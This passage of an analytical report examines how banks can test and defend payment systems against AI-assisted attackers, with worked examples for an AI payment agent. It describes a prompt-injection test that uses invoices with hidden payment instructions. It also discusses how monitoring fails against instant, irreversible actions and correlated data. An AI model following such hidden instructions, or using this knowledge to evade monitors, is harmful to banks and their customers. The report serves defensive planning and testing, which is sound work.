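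The theft scenario is closest to what attackers already do, but it leaves out how the thieves launder the money. A bank therefore cannot use it to test payment delays or freezes, the defences that hurt thieves most. Its victims are also the firms least likely to face demanding tests, because regulators reserve such tests mainly for institutions that matter to the whole system. The UK introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to reach a wider range of firms. Penetration testers cannot reproduce the main long-term harm, customers leaving, but a small bank's managers could rehearse for it by working out how many withdrawals the bank could meet each day.

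In the spying scenario, the intruders have several footholds in most large banks and authorities within three months. The banks notice anomalies but generally attribute them to system noise. The ECB and several national central banks see more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has got in. The intruders only read data, so the scenario does not test what happens if their government later wants to alter records or stop payments. The predicted loss of business also depends on the ESRB's assumption that stolen secrets reach foreign companies.

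The disruption scenario has the most useful decision point. A state obtains a frontier model that will probably leak to others within months. It uses the model to get into payment and settlement systems, and prepares a disinformation campaign to accompany the attack. Once it can no longer hide its use of the model, it attacks early with whatever access it has, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists will join in. A bank could test its defences against both a fully prepared attacker and one forced to act early. But the ESRB describes the state as second-tier in one place and highly capable in another, and a tester would need to know which. The scenario also ends with the damage, so it doesn't cover which services staff would restore first or how long that would take.

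In all three scenarios, the attacker uses AI but never targets it. None starts at a shared supplier, although the ESRB warns about shared suppliers elsewhere in the paper. The scenarios also assume that EU institutions, or at least financial authorities, have no access to the best models. That assumption became partly outdated when ENISA received Mythos 5 in September.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) sets out three scenarios that depend on how fast AI improves, how soon attackers get it and how quickly firms adapt. In the best case, defenders keep up but have to patch constantly. In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but disruption at a shared supplier or a telephone company affects several at once. In the worst case, unfixed flaws pile up and attackers exploit the same ones at many firms. These scenarios help officials plan, but a tester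 could not carry one out because none has an attacker with a specific goal. A team could combine the conditions from the Bank's middle case with the attacker from one of the ESRB's scenarios.

### How a threat-led penetration test works

A threat-led penetration test is an authorised attack on a firm's live systems that imitates a named type of attacker. In the UK, regulators can request a CBEST test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and firms can volunteer, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Only a small control group of senior staff knows about the test, so everyone else, including the security team, has to treat the attack as real.

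The regulator chooses which of the bank's services to test. It then agrees with the control group whether the testers should try to read data in the systems behind those services, change it or stop the systems working. The bank hires accredited outside specialists. Threat intelligence analysts study the bank as an attacker would, work out who might target it and write the scenarios, and penetration testers carry them out. The Bank of England suggests about six weeks for preparation, ten for intelligence, fourteen for the attacks and four for closing work, but whole projects average nine to twelve months.

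The testers have to obey the law and avoid real damage. Denial-of-service floods and physical attacks may be excluded, so a CBEST test might never try the kind of flood that the Iranian contractors used on American banks. If a scenario ends in destruction, the control group may let the testers get far enough to be able to wipe a system, then stop them. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a working login, so they have time to test the defences further in.

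Afterwards, the testers report how far they got in each scenario, which weaknesses they found, and what they think they could have done with more time. They also assess how well staff detected and responded to the attack. The test has no pass mark. The bank agrees a list of repairs with the regulator, which checks progress for six to twelve months or longer. Other firms see only an anonymised summary of many tests.

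The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) follows the same pattern with more detailed rules. Each test has at least three scenarios, which together must include an attack that stops a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes it. The attacks last at least 12 weeks. Testers may try to enter a building if the bank formally consents and the attempt is legal. After the attacks, the security team writes its own report, matching what it noticed against each step the testers took, and the two sides replay the attack together.

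DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, now requires large euro-area banks to run these tests at least every three years, as A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains. TIBER-EU is guidance on how to comply, and DORA and its technical standards take precedence if the guidance differs from them (ECB, 2025).

### What the 2025 tests found

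The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 tests, in which the testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They usually got in through a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or an insider. They succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per test. The Bank does not give the number that failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

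Most of the weaknesses testers found were ordinary, such as unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets, accounts with more rights than they needed, and help desks that barely checked who was calling. Some firms' monitoring was too poorly tuned to detect data leaving or an attack in its early stages. This matches the NCSC's view in November 2026 that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

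The same findings provide little information about the strongest attackers. A tester who finds a password in a spreadsheet has no reason to use a secret software flaw, so the bank learns nothing about how it would cope with one. The Bank of England also describes the motives of the attackers that testers imitated as disruption and financial gain, and mentions espionage only when describing capable attackers in general. If the scenarios had the same emphasis, testers have spent less time on spying than on theft and sabotage.

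### Adding AI to the tests

Regulators are starting to include AI in these tests, mainly as the attacker's tool. In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden told MPs who had called for AI-specific stress tests that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By then, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a group of UK authorities and financial firms, had published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI.

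In July, the Bank of England added that this work would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to failures that spread through technology suppliers. It also wants to know whether existing arrangements would still work if AI left less time to contain an attack. The trade body UK Finance (2026) interprets the plans as including CBEST and STAR-FS, but the Bank refers only to "different forms" of testing.

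Simultaneous disruption matters because banks share the people who would help them recover. Suppose ten banks use the same software supplier, which can restore only one client at a time and needs a day for each. Every bank that tests its recovery alone will recover in one day. If an attack hits all ten together, the average wait is five and a half days and the last bank waits ten.

The Bank tested many firms together in its 2024 cyber stress test, which examined disruption across the system. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that firms may have no substitute for some wholesale payment services, which handle large payments between institutions. A simulated attack on one bank's network would be unlikely to reveal that.

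Many banks have done little testing of their own. KPMG (2026) reports that over 90% of banking executives believe their bank could cope with a major AI failure or attack, but around half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG sells advice on such matters, but if its figures are even roughly right, much of this confidence is based on little or no testing.

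Tests of AI systems as targets are less developed. None of the weaknesses in the 2025 CBEST summary involves a bank's own AI models. Testers could include the payment agent by sending it invoices with a hidden instruction to pay one penny to an account the bank controls. They would need many attempts, because an agent can resist an instruction once and follow it the next time. If the true success rate is 5%, ten independent attempts will all fail 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the testers need 59 failures in a row, since

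0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

Testers should also vary the wording of their attacks, as a real attacker would. The result applies only to the model version they tested. An AI supplier may replace its model several times in the three years between DORA tests, so the bank should repeat this part of the test after every change of model.

### How tests mislead

Threat-led tests tend to copy attackers who have already struck. The Bank of England wants scenarios that are probable rather than just possible, supported by evidence from real attacks. This keeps testers from inventing far-fetched threats, but past incidents understate the worst case, and AI makes the evidence outdated sooner. On the Bank's indicative timetable, a test that began in January 2026 would have had its scenarios ready in late April and finished its attacks in early August. According to the ESRB, models from the end of 2025 completed on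 average only 34% of AISI's test "The Last Ones". Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, appeared in April, the month those scenarios were due.

Intelligence can also be wrong about the target. In the ESRB's disruption scenario, analysts learn that a hostile state has the model but expect it to attack the defence industry, energy and water. A test based on their advice could have left out the attack that came. TIBER-EU allows for this with an optional "scenario-X", which can use methods that nobody has seen yet. Only one of the three scenarios can be a scenario-X, and a bank worried about AI has good reason to include it. The Bank of England also encourages firms to change testing companies between CBEST tests, so that the same people don't keep trying the same ideas.

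Tests are also commonly limited to the firm's own systems. A bank cannot authorise an attack on its supplier's computers, so testers often imitate a compromised supplier by starting with the supplier's login to the bank. This shows how the bank would respond to a compromised supplier, but not how easily someone could break into the supplier. TIBER-EU permits joint tests that include a technology supplier and several of its clients. These come much closer to the attack a state would choose under Nagaraj and Lee's model.

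Theft and sudden disruption are easier to test than slow corruption of data. TIBER-EU requires an attack on the accuracy of data, but testers can often reach their objective by proving that they could change one record. A saboteur might instead change a few suppliers' details every day. If staff notice after 60 days and the bank keeps backups for only 30, every backup will contain false records. To test for this, the bank could add invented suppliers to its records, alter their details a little at a time, and measure how long staff or software take to notice.

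Most tests also end before recovery begins. At the end of a TIBER-EU test, the testers remove their tools and the bank changes the passwords they obtained. Nobody has to rebuild a wiped payment system or work out which of yesterday's payments went through. A bank may therefore do well in the test and still not know how long an outage would last. It needs a separate exercise in which staff restore the payment records on clean machines and measure the time until they can send the first correct payment.

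### Attackers who wait

The spies in the ESRB's scenario take three months to establish themselves, about as long as the attack stage of a threat-led test. The serious harm comes in the years that follow.

A patient attacker can wait for the bank to make a mistake. Suppose that, on average, a new way in appears once every two years, perhaps because a supplier leaks a password. The chance that one appears during a 14-week test is

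1 − e^(−0.5 × 14/52) ≈ 13%.

Over five years, it is

1 − e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 92%.

Suppose a regulator thinks the bank is equally likely to be this exposed or to be ten times safer, with a new way in appearing only once every 20 years. If no new way in appears during the test, the probability that the bank is the exposed kind falls only from 50% to 47%. The test is much better evidence about weaknesses that already exist, because testers look for those.

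An intruder who stays for years also gives the defenders more chances to notice him. But testers in a hurry are easier to notice than a spy, because they may need to log in every day for 14 weeks, while a spy might log in twice a year. A rule that raises an alert after five unusual logins in a week would catch the testers and miss the spy, leaving the bank too confident in its monitoring. Volt Typhoon's hackers use genuine logins and tools already present in the network, according to NCSC comments in the Bank of England's summary, so even their rare visits may not look unusual. And if the bank deletes its logs after a year, it will have no record of how an intruder in his third year got in.

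The ECB lets banks give testers "leg-ups", such as information that an advanced attacker could have gathered with longer to prepare. These can make up for some of the time testers lack. For a payment system, they might include which suppliers' logins give access to it and which days the bank is shortest of cash. The testers can then show what a spy could do on the day an attack would do the most harm, but not whether anyone would have noticed him during the years before. To find that out, the control group could create an unused account that appears to have wide powers over the payment system but opens nothing, and measure how many months pass before somebody questions it.

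## Choosing controls, with one payment system worked through

Tests usually find more weaknesses than a bank can fix in a year. To decide what to fix first, the team needs to know which attacker each control would stop, because a control that stops a thief may make no difference to a state.

### Which controls stop which attacker

Tracing and recalling stolen funds works only against attackers who need to cash out, including state-directed thieves such as TraderTraitor. Spies and saboteurs take no money, so the bank has nothing to trace or recall.

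Payment limits and delays also work against theft, because they reduce how much money can leave before someone notices, but they don't stop a spy from reading payment records. To limit that, the bank has to restrict how many records each login can read and raise an alarm when one reads far more than its role requires.

Separate credentials and offline recovery matter most against disruption. The login that runs the payment agent should not be able to change the backups or the tools that clerks use to release payments by hand, so that an intruder who steals it can stop the agent but cannot block recovery. Offline recovery means keeping clean copies of records and software on equipment with no connection to the live network. Most thieves would have no reason to attack these copies. Extortionists are the exception among criminals because they make money by stopping a bank's work, so offline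 copies weaken their threats too.

### Actions that finish before the alarm

Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring cannot reduce the chance of an action that is both instant and irreversible. Suppose such actions happen at random, at an average rate of Λ (capital lambda) a year. The chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT).

If a payment agent sends a disastrous, irrevocable payment once every ten years on average, Λ is 0.1 and the chance of at least one over five years is 39%. Adding monitors doesn't lower that chance, because every alarm comes after the money has gone. If the bank removes half of the agent's opportunities to send such a payment, for example by taking away its permission to pay certain recipients, Λ halves and the chance falls to 22%. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading firms already take this approach by blocking oversized orders before they leave the firm,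 since nobody can take back a completed trade.

The proof assumes that the action takes no time, and that Λ depends only on what the agent can do, not on how the bank monitors it or intervenes. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so it matters how well they fit. They fit a single payment through a real-time system. They fit a large theft less well, because a thief usually sends many payments, and monitoring that misses the first can still stop later ones. They also fit badly if the intruder spends weeks in the network beforehand, because catching him there would lower Λ.

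With a settlement delay, the agent's action is no longer instant. If a payment becomes final four hours after the agent releases it, staff can stop it whenever detection and reaction together take less than four hours. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do, but it prevents theft only if someone checks the payments before they become final.

### A thief who controls the agent

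Consider an invented bank that sends 3,000 payments an hour over a ten-hour day, with an AI agent deciding which to release. A thief makes the agent send 30 payments an hour, each of €1 million, to his accomplices. The bank finds out after two hours, and other banks return 60% of the money. The bank loses

30 × 2 × €1 million × 40% = €24 million.

Now suppose the bank holds every payment above €250,000 for longer than detection takes, and cancels the held payments when it discovers the theft. The thief can get money out only in payments of €250,000 or less, so the loss falls to

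30 × 2 × €250,000 × 40% = €6 million.

A two-hour hold may be too short, because two hours may be only the average time to detection. Suppose the chance that the theft is still undetected after h hours is e^(−h/2), which gives an average of two hours. If the thief ignores the limit and keeps sending €1 million payments, an average of 60 × e^(−h/2) of them get through a hold of h hours. With a two-hour hold, 22 payments get through and the expected loss is €8.8 million, more than the €6 million he can expect to take with small payments. With a four-hour hold, about eight get through and the expected loss is €3.2 million, so he does better with small payments. The hold must last at least 2 hours 46 minutes to limit the expected loss to €6 million whichever he chooses.

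The €6 million also depends on the thief sending no more than 30 payments an hour. If AI helps him manage enough accomplices' accounts to send 120, the loss rises back to €24 million. The bank can prevent this by capping the total value of payments to new payees. A cap of €3 million an hour would limit the loss to €2.4 million, however many payments he sends, as long as he cannot pass his accomplices off as existing payees. The bank has to enforce both the hold and the cap in software that the agent cannot change, because the thief controls the agent.

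Faster detection would help too, but it brings more false alarms. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average time to detect an attack is

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) ÷ D),

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the rate of false alarms and D measures how much evidence of an attack each check provides. If the bank checks every five minutes, accepts one false alarm per 1,000 checks and has a D of 0.3, detection takes 118 minutes, or about two hours. If it accepts one false alarm per 100 checks, detection takes 79 minutes and the thief's €6 million falls to about €4 million. The price is more than one false alarm a day, compared with one every eight working days.

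Under the formula, checking twice as often halves the time to detection only if each check still provides as much evidence. At 30 fraudulent payments an hour, a check every two and a half minutes covers half as many of them as a check every five, so D halves as well and detection still takes 116 minutes.

The bank should also monitor the payments the agent attempts, not just those that go out, because once the cap blocks most of the thief's payments, the completed ones may look almost normal.

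### A state that corrupts the screening data

The same agent compares each payment with sanctions lists and with the bank's own list of suspicious accounts. A hostile state alters this data so that thousands of ordinary payees appear to match, and the agent holds their payments. The €250,000 limit does not prevent this, because the attacker wants to block payments.

Euros lost to theft would be the wrong measure of this attack. The team should instead measure the hours it takes to restore the service and the number of payments blocked. Staff have to switch the agent off, since they can trust neither its holds nor its releases, so the backlog at the end is

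(payments due per hour − payments clerks can release per hour) × hours to restore.

With 3,000 payments due each hour, the backlog would be:

| | 20 working hours to restore | 4 working hours to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks release 500 an hour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Clerks release 1,000 an hour | 40,000 | 8,000 |

Letting clerks release twice as many payments cuts the backlog by a fifth, while keeping a clean offline copy that shortens the repair from 20 hours to four cuts it by four-fifths. The backlog figure gives every payment equal weight, so the bank also needs a list of those to release first, such as wages and payments to clearing houses.

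An offline copy helps only if staff know that nobody has tampered with it. They can check a sanctions list by downloading the official version again and comparing the two. The bank's own list has no outside original to check against, so recent copies may already contain changes that an attacker made gradually.

Extra monitors may not help either, if they all read the same corrupted data. Nagaraj and Lee show that when monitors' errors have correlation r, averaging the outputs of N monitors reduces the error variance to r + (1 − r) ÷ N of a single monitor's. With r at 0.5, five monitors reduce it to 60%, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 50%. A second monitor with a different source, such as customers' complaints about missing payments, would help more than ten that read the screening list.

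The control against theft can slow recovery from this attack. If 4% of the bank's payments exceed €250,000, then 2,000 payments in a backlog of 50,000 would wait another four hours after clerks released them. The bank could suspend the hold that day, but a thief might be waiting for that. It would be safer to suspend the hold only for payees that staff have confirmed from the offline records, and to keep the hourly cap on new payees.

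### The two lists and their costs

| Against the thief | Cost in speed and false alarms | Against the state | Cost in speed and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour hold above €250,000 | 120 payments an hour arrive late, nearly all of them honest | Offline copies of data and software | No delay on normal days; staff must check recent changes by hand after a restore |
| €3 million hourly cap on payments to new payees | Honest customers wait on busy days, for example when many people buy houses | Separate logins for the agent, the screening data and the backups | Urgent repairs take longer because more people have to take part |
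| More sensitive theft alarm | More than one false alarm a day | Alarm when the share of held payments jumps | False alarms whenever governments publish long new sanctions lists |
| Agreements with other banks for fast freezes and recalls | No delay to payments, but a mistaken recall freezes an honest person's money | Clerks trained to release payments by hand | Far slower than the agent, with more mistakes |

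The hold burdens customers most, delaying 1,200 payments a day. Exempting payees the customer has paid before would remove most of the delays, but it would also reopen the route attackers used in India, where they changed existing business records. The bank could keep the hold for any payee whose details have changed in the past month.

The controls against the state disrupt daily operations less, because most of them slow nothing down until something goes wrong. They mainly require money and staff time for equipment and training that may never be needed, which makes them easy to cut from a budget.

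### What supervisors asked for in 2026

In 2026, supervisors mainly asked firms to repair software faster and recover from disruption. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury told firms to find and fix flaws more quickly, keep track of outside software, control access to their networks and be ready to recover. They judged that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, but said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

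The EU authorities went further in *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (ESRB, 2026), dated 25 June and published on 7 July. According to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ESRB called for a coordinated response from AI companies, software suppliers, banks and authorities.

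The most specific demands came on the same day from Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave large euro-area banks until 31 October to submit an action plan. It went to 110 institutions, according to The Star's *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (2026). In the short term, she wanted faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers. In the longer term, she wanted banks to segment their networks, give each account only the access it needs, replace obsolete systems and rehearse recovery. She also postponed an annual IT risk questionnaire by five months so that banks could concentrate on this work.

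The journalist Francesco Canepa reported that the US Federal Reserve had set no public deadlines. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, favoured "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI.

At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes his call for firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. This is much harder than restoring a list. If the invented bank could no longer trust its machines, staff would have to reinstall the operating systems, the payment software, the agent and the records in the right order. If that took 40 working hours and clerks released 500 payments an hour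 in the meantime, the backlog would reach 100,000 payments. The FSB (2026) reports that Bailey also asked authorities to support the safe release of AI models, which no bank can arrange for itself.

Neither the UK statement nor Buch's letter mentions holding or recalling payments. Both are about cybersecurity, and banks have separate rules on fraud, so the omission is understandable. But a bank that based its whole plan on these two documents would leave out the controls that hurt thieves most.

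### Patching fast without breaking the service

Banks normally test patches (software changes that repair flaws) before installing them, because a faulty one can stop the service it was meant to protect. According to the ESRB, AI makes this testing period more dangerous because a published patch shows attackers which part of the program was weak, and AI can work backwards from the patch to a usable attack in much less than a day. This used to take weeks. The ESRB calls the result an "unpatchable" time window, in which a bank would have to test and install the patch faster than attackers can exploit the flaw.

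Patching in a hurry has its own risks. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

A simple calculation shows how AI changes the choice between patching immediately and testing first. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs €5 million, and three days of testing reduce that chance to 0.2%. Suppose also that an attack through the flaw would cost €50 million.

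| Chance of attack per day while unpatched | Expected cost of patching at once | Expected cost of testing for three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| 0.5% | €100,000 | €760,000 |

The bank should test before patching in the first case and patch at once in the second. The two choices cost the same when the daily chance of attack is 0.06%.

However, AI also increases the number of flaws that suppliers find and repair. If the bank installed 50 untested patches a month, it would cause one outage a month on average. It could leave the minor flaws for later, but the ESRB warns that attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack.

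The UK authorities wanted firms to repair flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", and Buch also asked for both speed and stability. Her letter's partial answer is to start with systems that face the internet. The invented bank could patch its website within hours and accept the risk of a short outage. For the payment agent, it could block outside connections to the flawed part while it tests the patch on a standby copy, then switch to that copy and keep the old one in case the patch fails. This costs more because the bank has to run two copies of the system, and it doesn't help with a flaw in a part that must stay connected.

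The ESRB describes a similar choice during an attack. An automatic response can shut an intruder out immediately but may interrupt the service, while waiting for a person gives the intruder more time. With clerks releasing 500 payments an hour, a false alarm that stopped the whole agent for 15 minutes would delay 625 payments. The bank could let the alarm automatically stop only payments to new payees, and have a person decide whether to stop the whole agent. That would block the thief quickly without giving a saboteur an easy way to halt the agent by setting off alarms.

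### Faster use of existing rules, or limits on dependence?

Supervisors could respond to AI by making banks implement existing rules faster, or by limiting how many banks depend on the same supplier. The Bank for International Settlements paper *When machines attack* favours existing frameworks, provided that firms implement them faster. Buch similarly wrote that AI increases the speed and scale of existing risks more than it creates new ones, and that DORA's requirements remain valid.

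The 2025 CBEST tests and the NCSC's findings on recent attacks mostly support this view, because both pointed to ordinary weaknesses. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These figures show that banks have plenty of room to improve, but they also make it harder to believe that banks will soon do everything faster, when most had not fully managed it at the old speed.

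Nagaraj and Lee want authorities to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because monitoring cannot remove the risk that its users share. Adrian and colleagues consider the growing reach of a single breach the main concern for financial stability. The ESRB notes that there is not yet a fully effective way to reduce these risks, and that action by individual banks is unlikely to be enough when the flaw is in something they share.

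A limit would change the worst case much more than the average. Suppose 100 banks use one model, and each year there is a 2% chance that an attack stops it. On average, two banks a year lose their service. If authorities spread the banks equally over four models, each with an independent 2% risk, the average is still two. The chance that at least one model stops rises to 7.8%, but the chance that all 100 banks lose their service in the same year falls from 2% to about one in six million.

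That last figure assumes the four models fail independently, which is optimistic. They may run on the same cloud, and a state could attack all four at once. In the earlier example, the state that expected no retaliation preferred to attack any supplier with seven or more customers, so it would still attack one with 25, though it would do about a quarter of the damage. A limit could also push some banks towards suppliers with weaker security. Supervisors would struggle to enforce it, because the supplier registers that DORA requires may miss companies further down the supply chain, and some institutions don't have to keep one.

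So far, European authorities have chosen to oversee technology suppliers rather than limit how many banks depend on each one. According to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*, the authorities are asking major suppliers how they manage AI-enabled threats. This may make each supplier safer, but it won't reduce the number of banks that depend on it.

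The case for carrying out existing rules faster is stronger against thieves and common intrusions, because doing so addresses the weaknesses that attackers are known to use. It does not remove the main danger from a state that wants to stop many banks at once. Nagaraj and Lee's argument for limits is sound in principle, but their numbers are illustrative, so a supervisor cannot use them to judge whether 25 banks per model is too many or too few.

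Supervisors could start with a rule that is easier to check: each bank must be able to make its essential payments for several days without its AI supplier. The invented bank could comply by using a second model from another company, or by keeping a list of its most important payments and clerks who can release 1,000 payments an hour. The rule would reduce what a state could gain by attacking the supplier, though it would not make the supplier harder to attack. It would also help if a government ordered the supplier to switch off its models, as happened in June.
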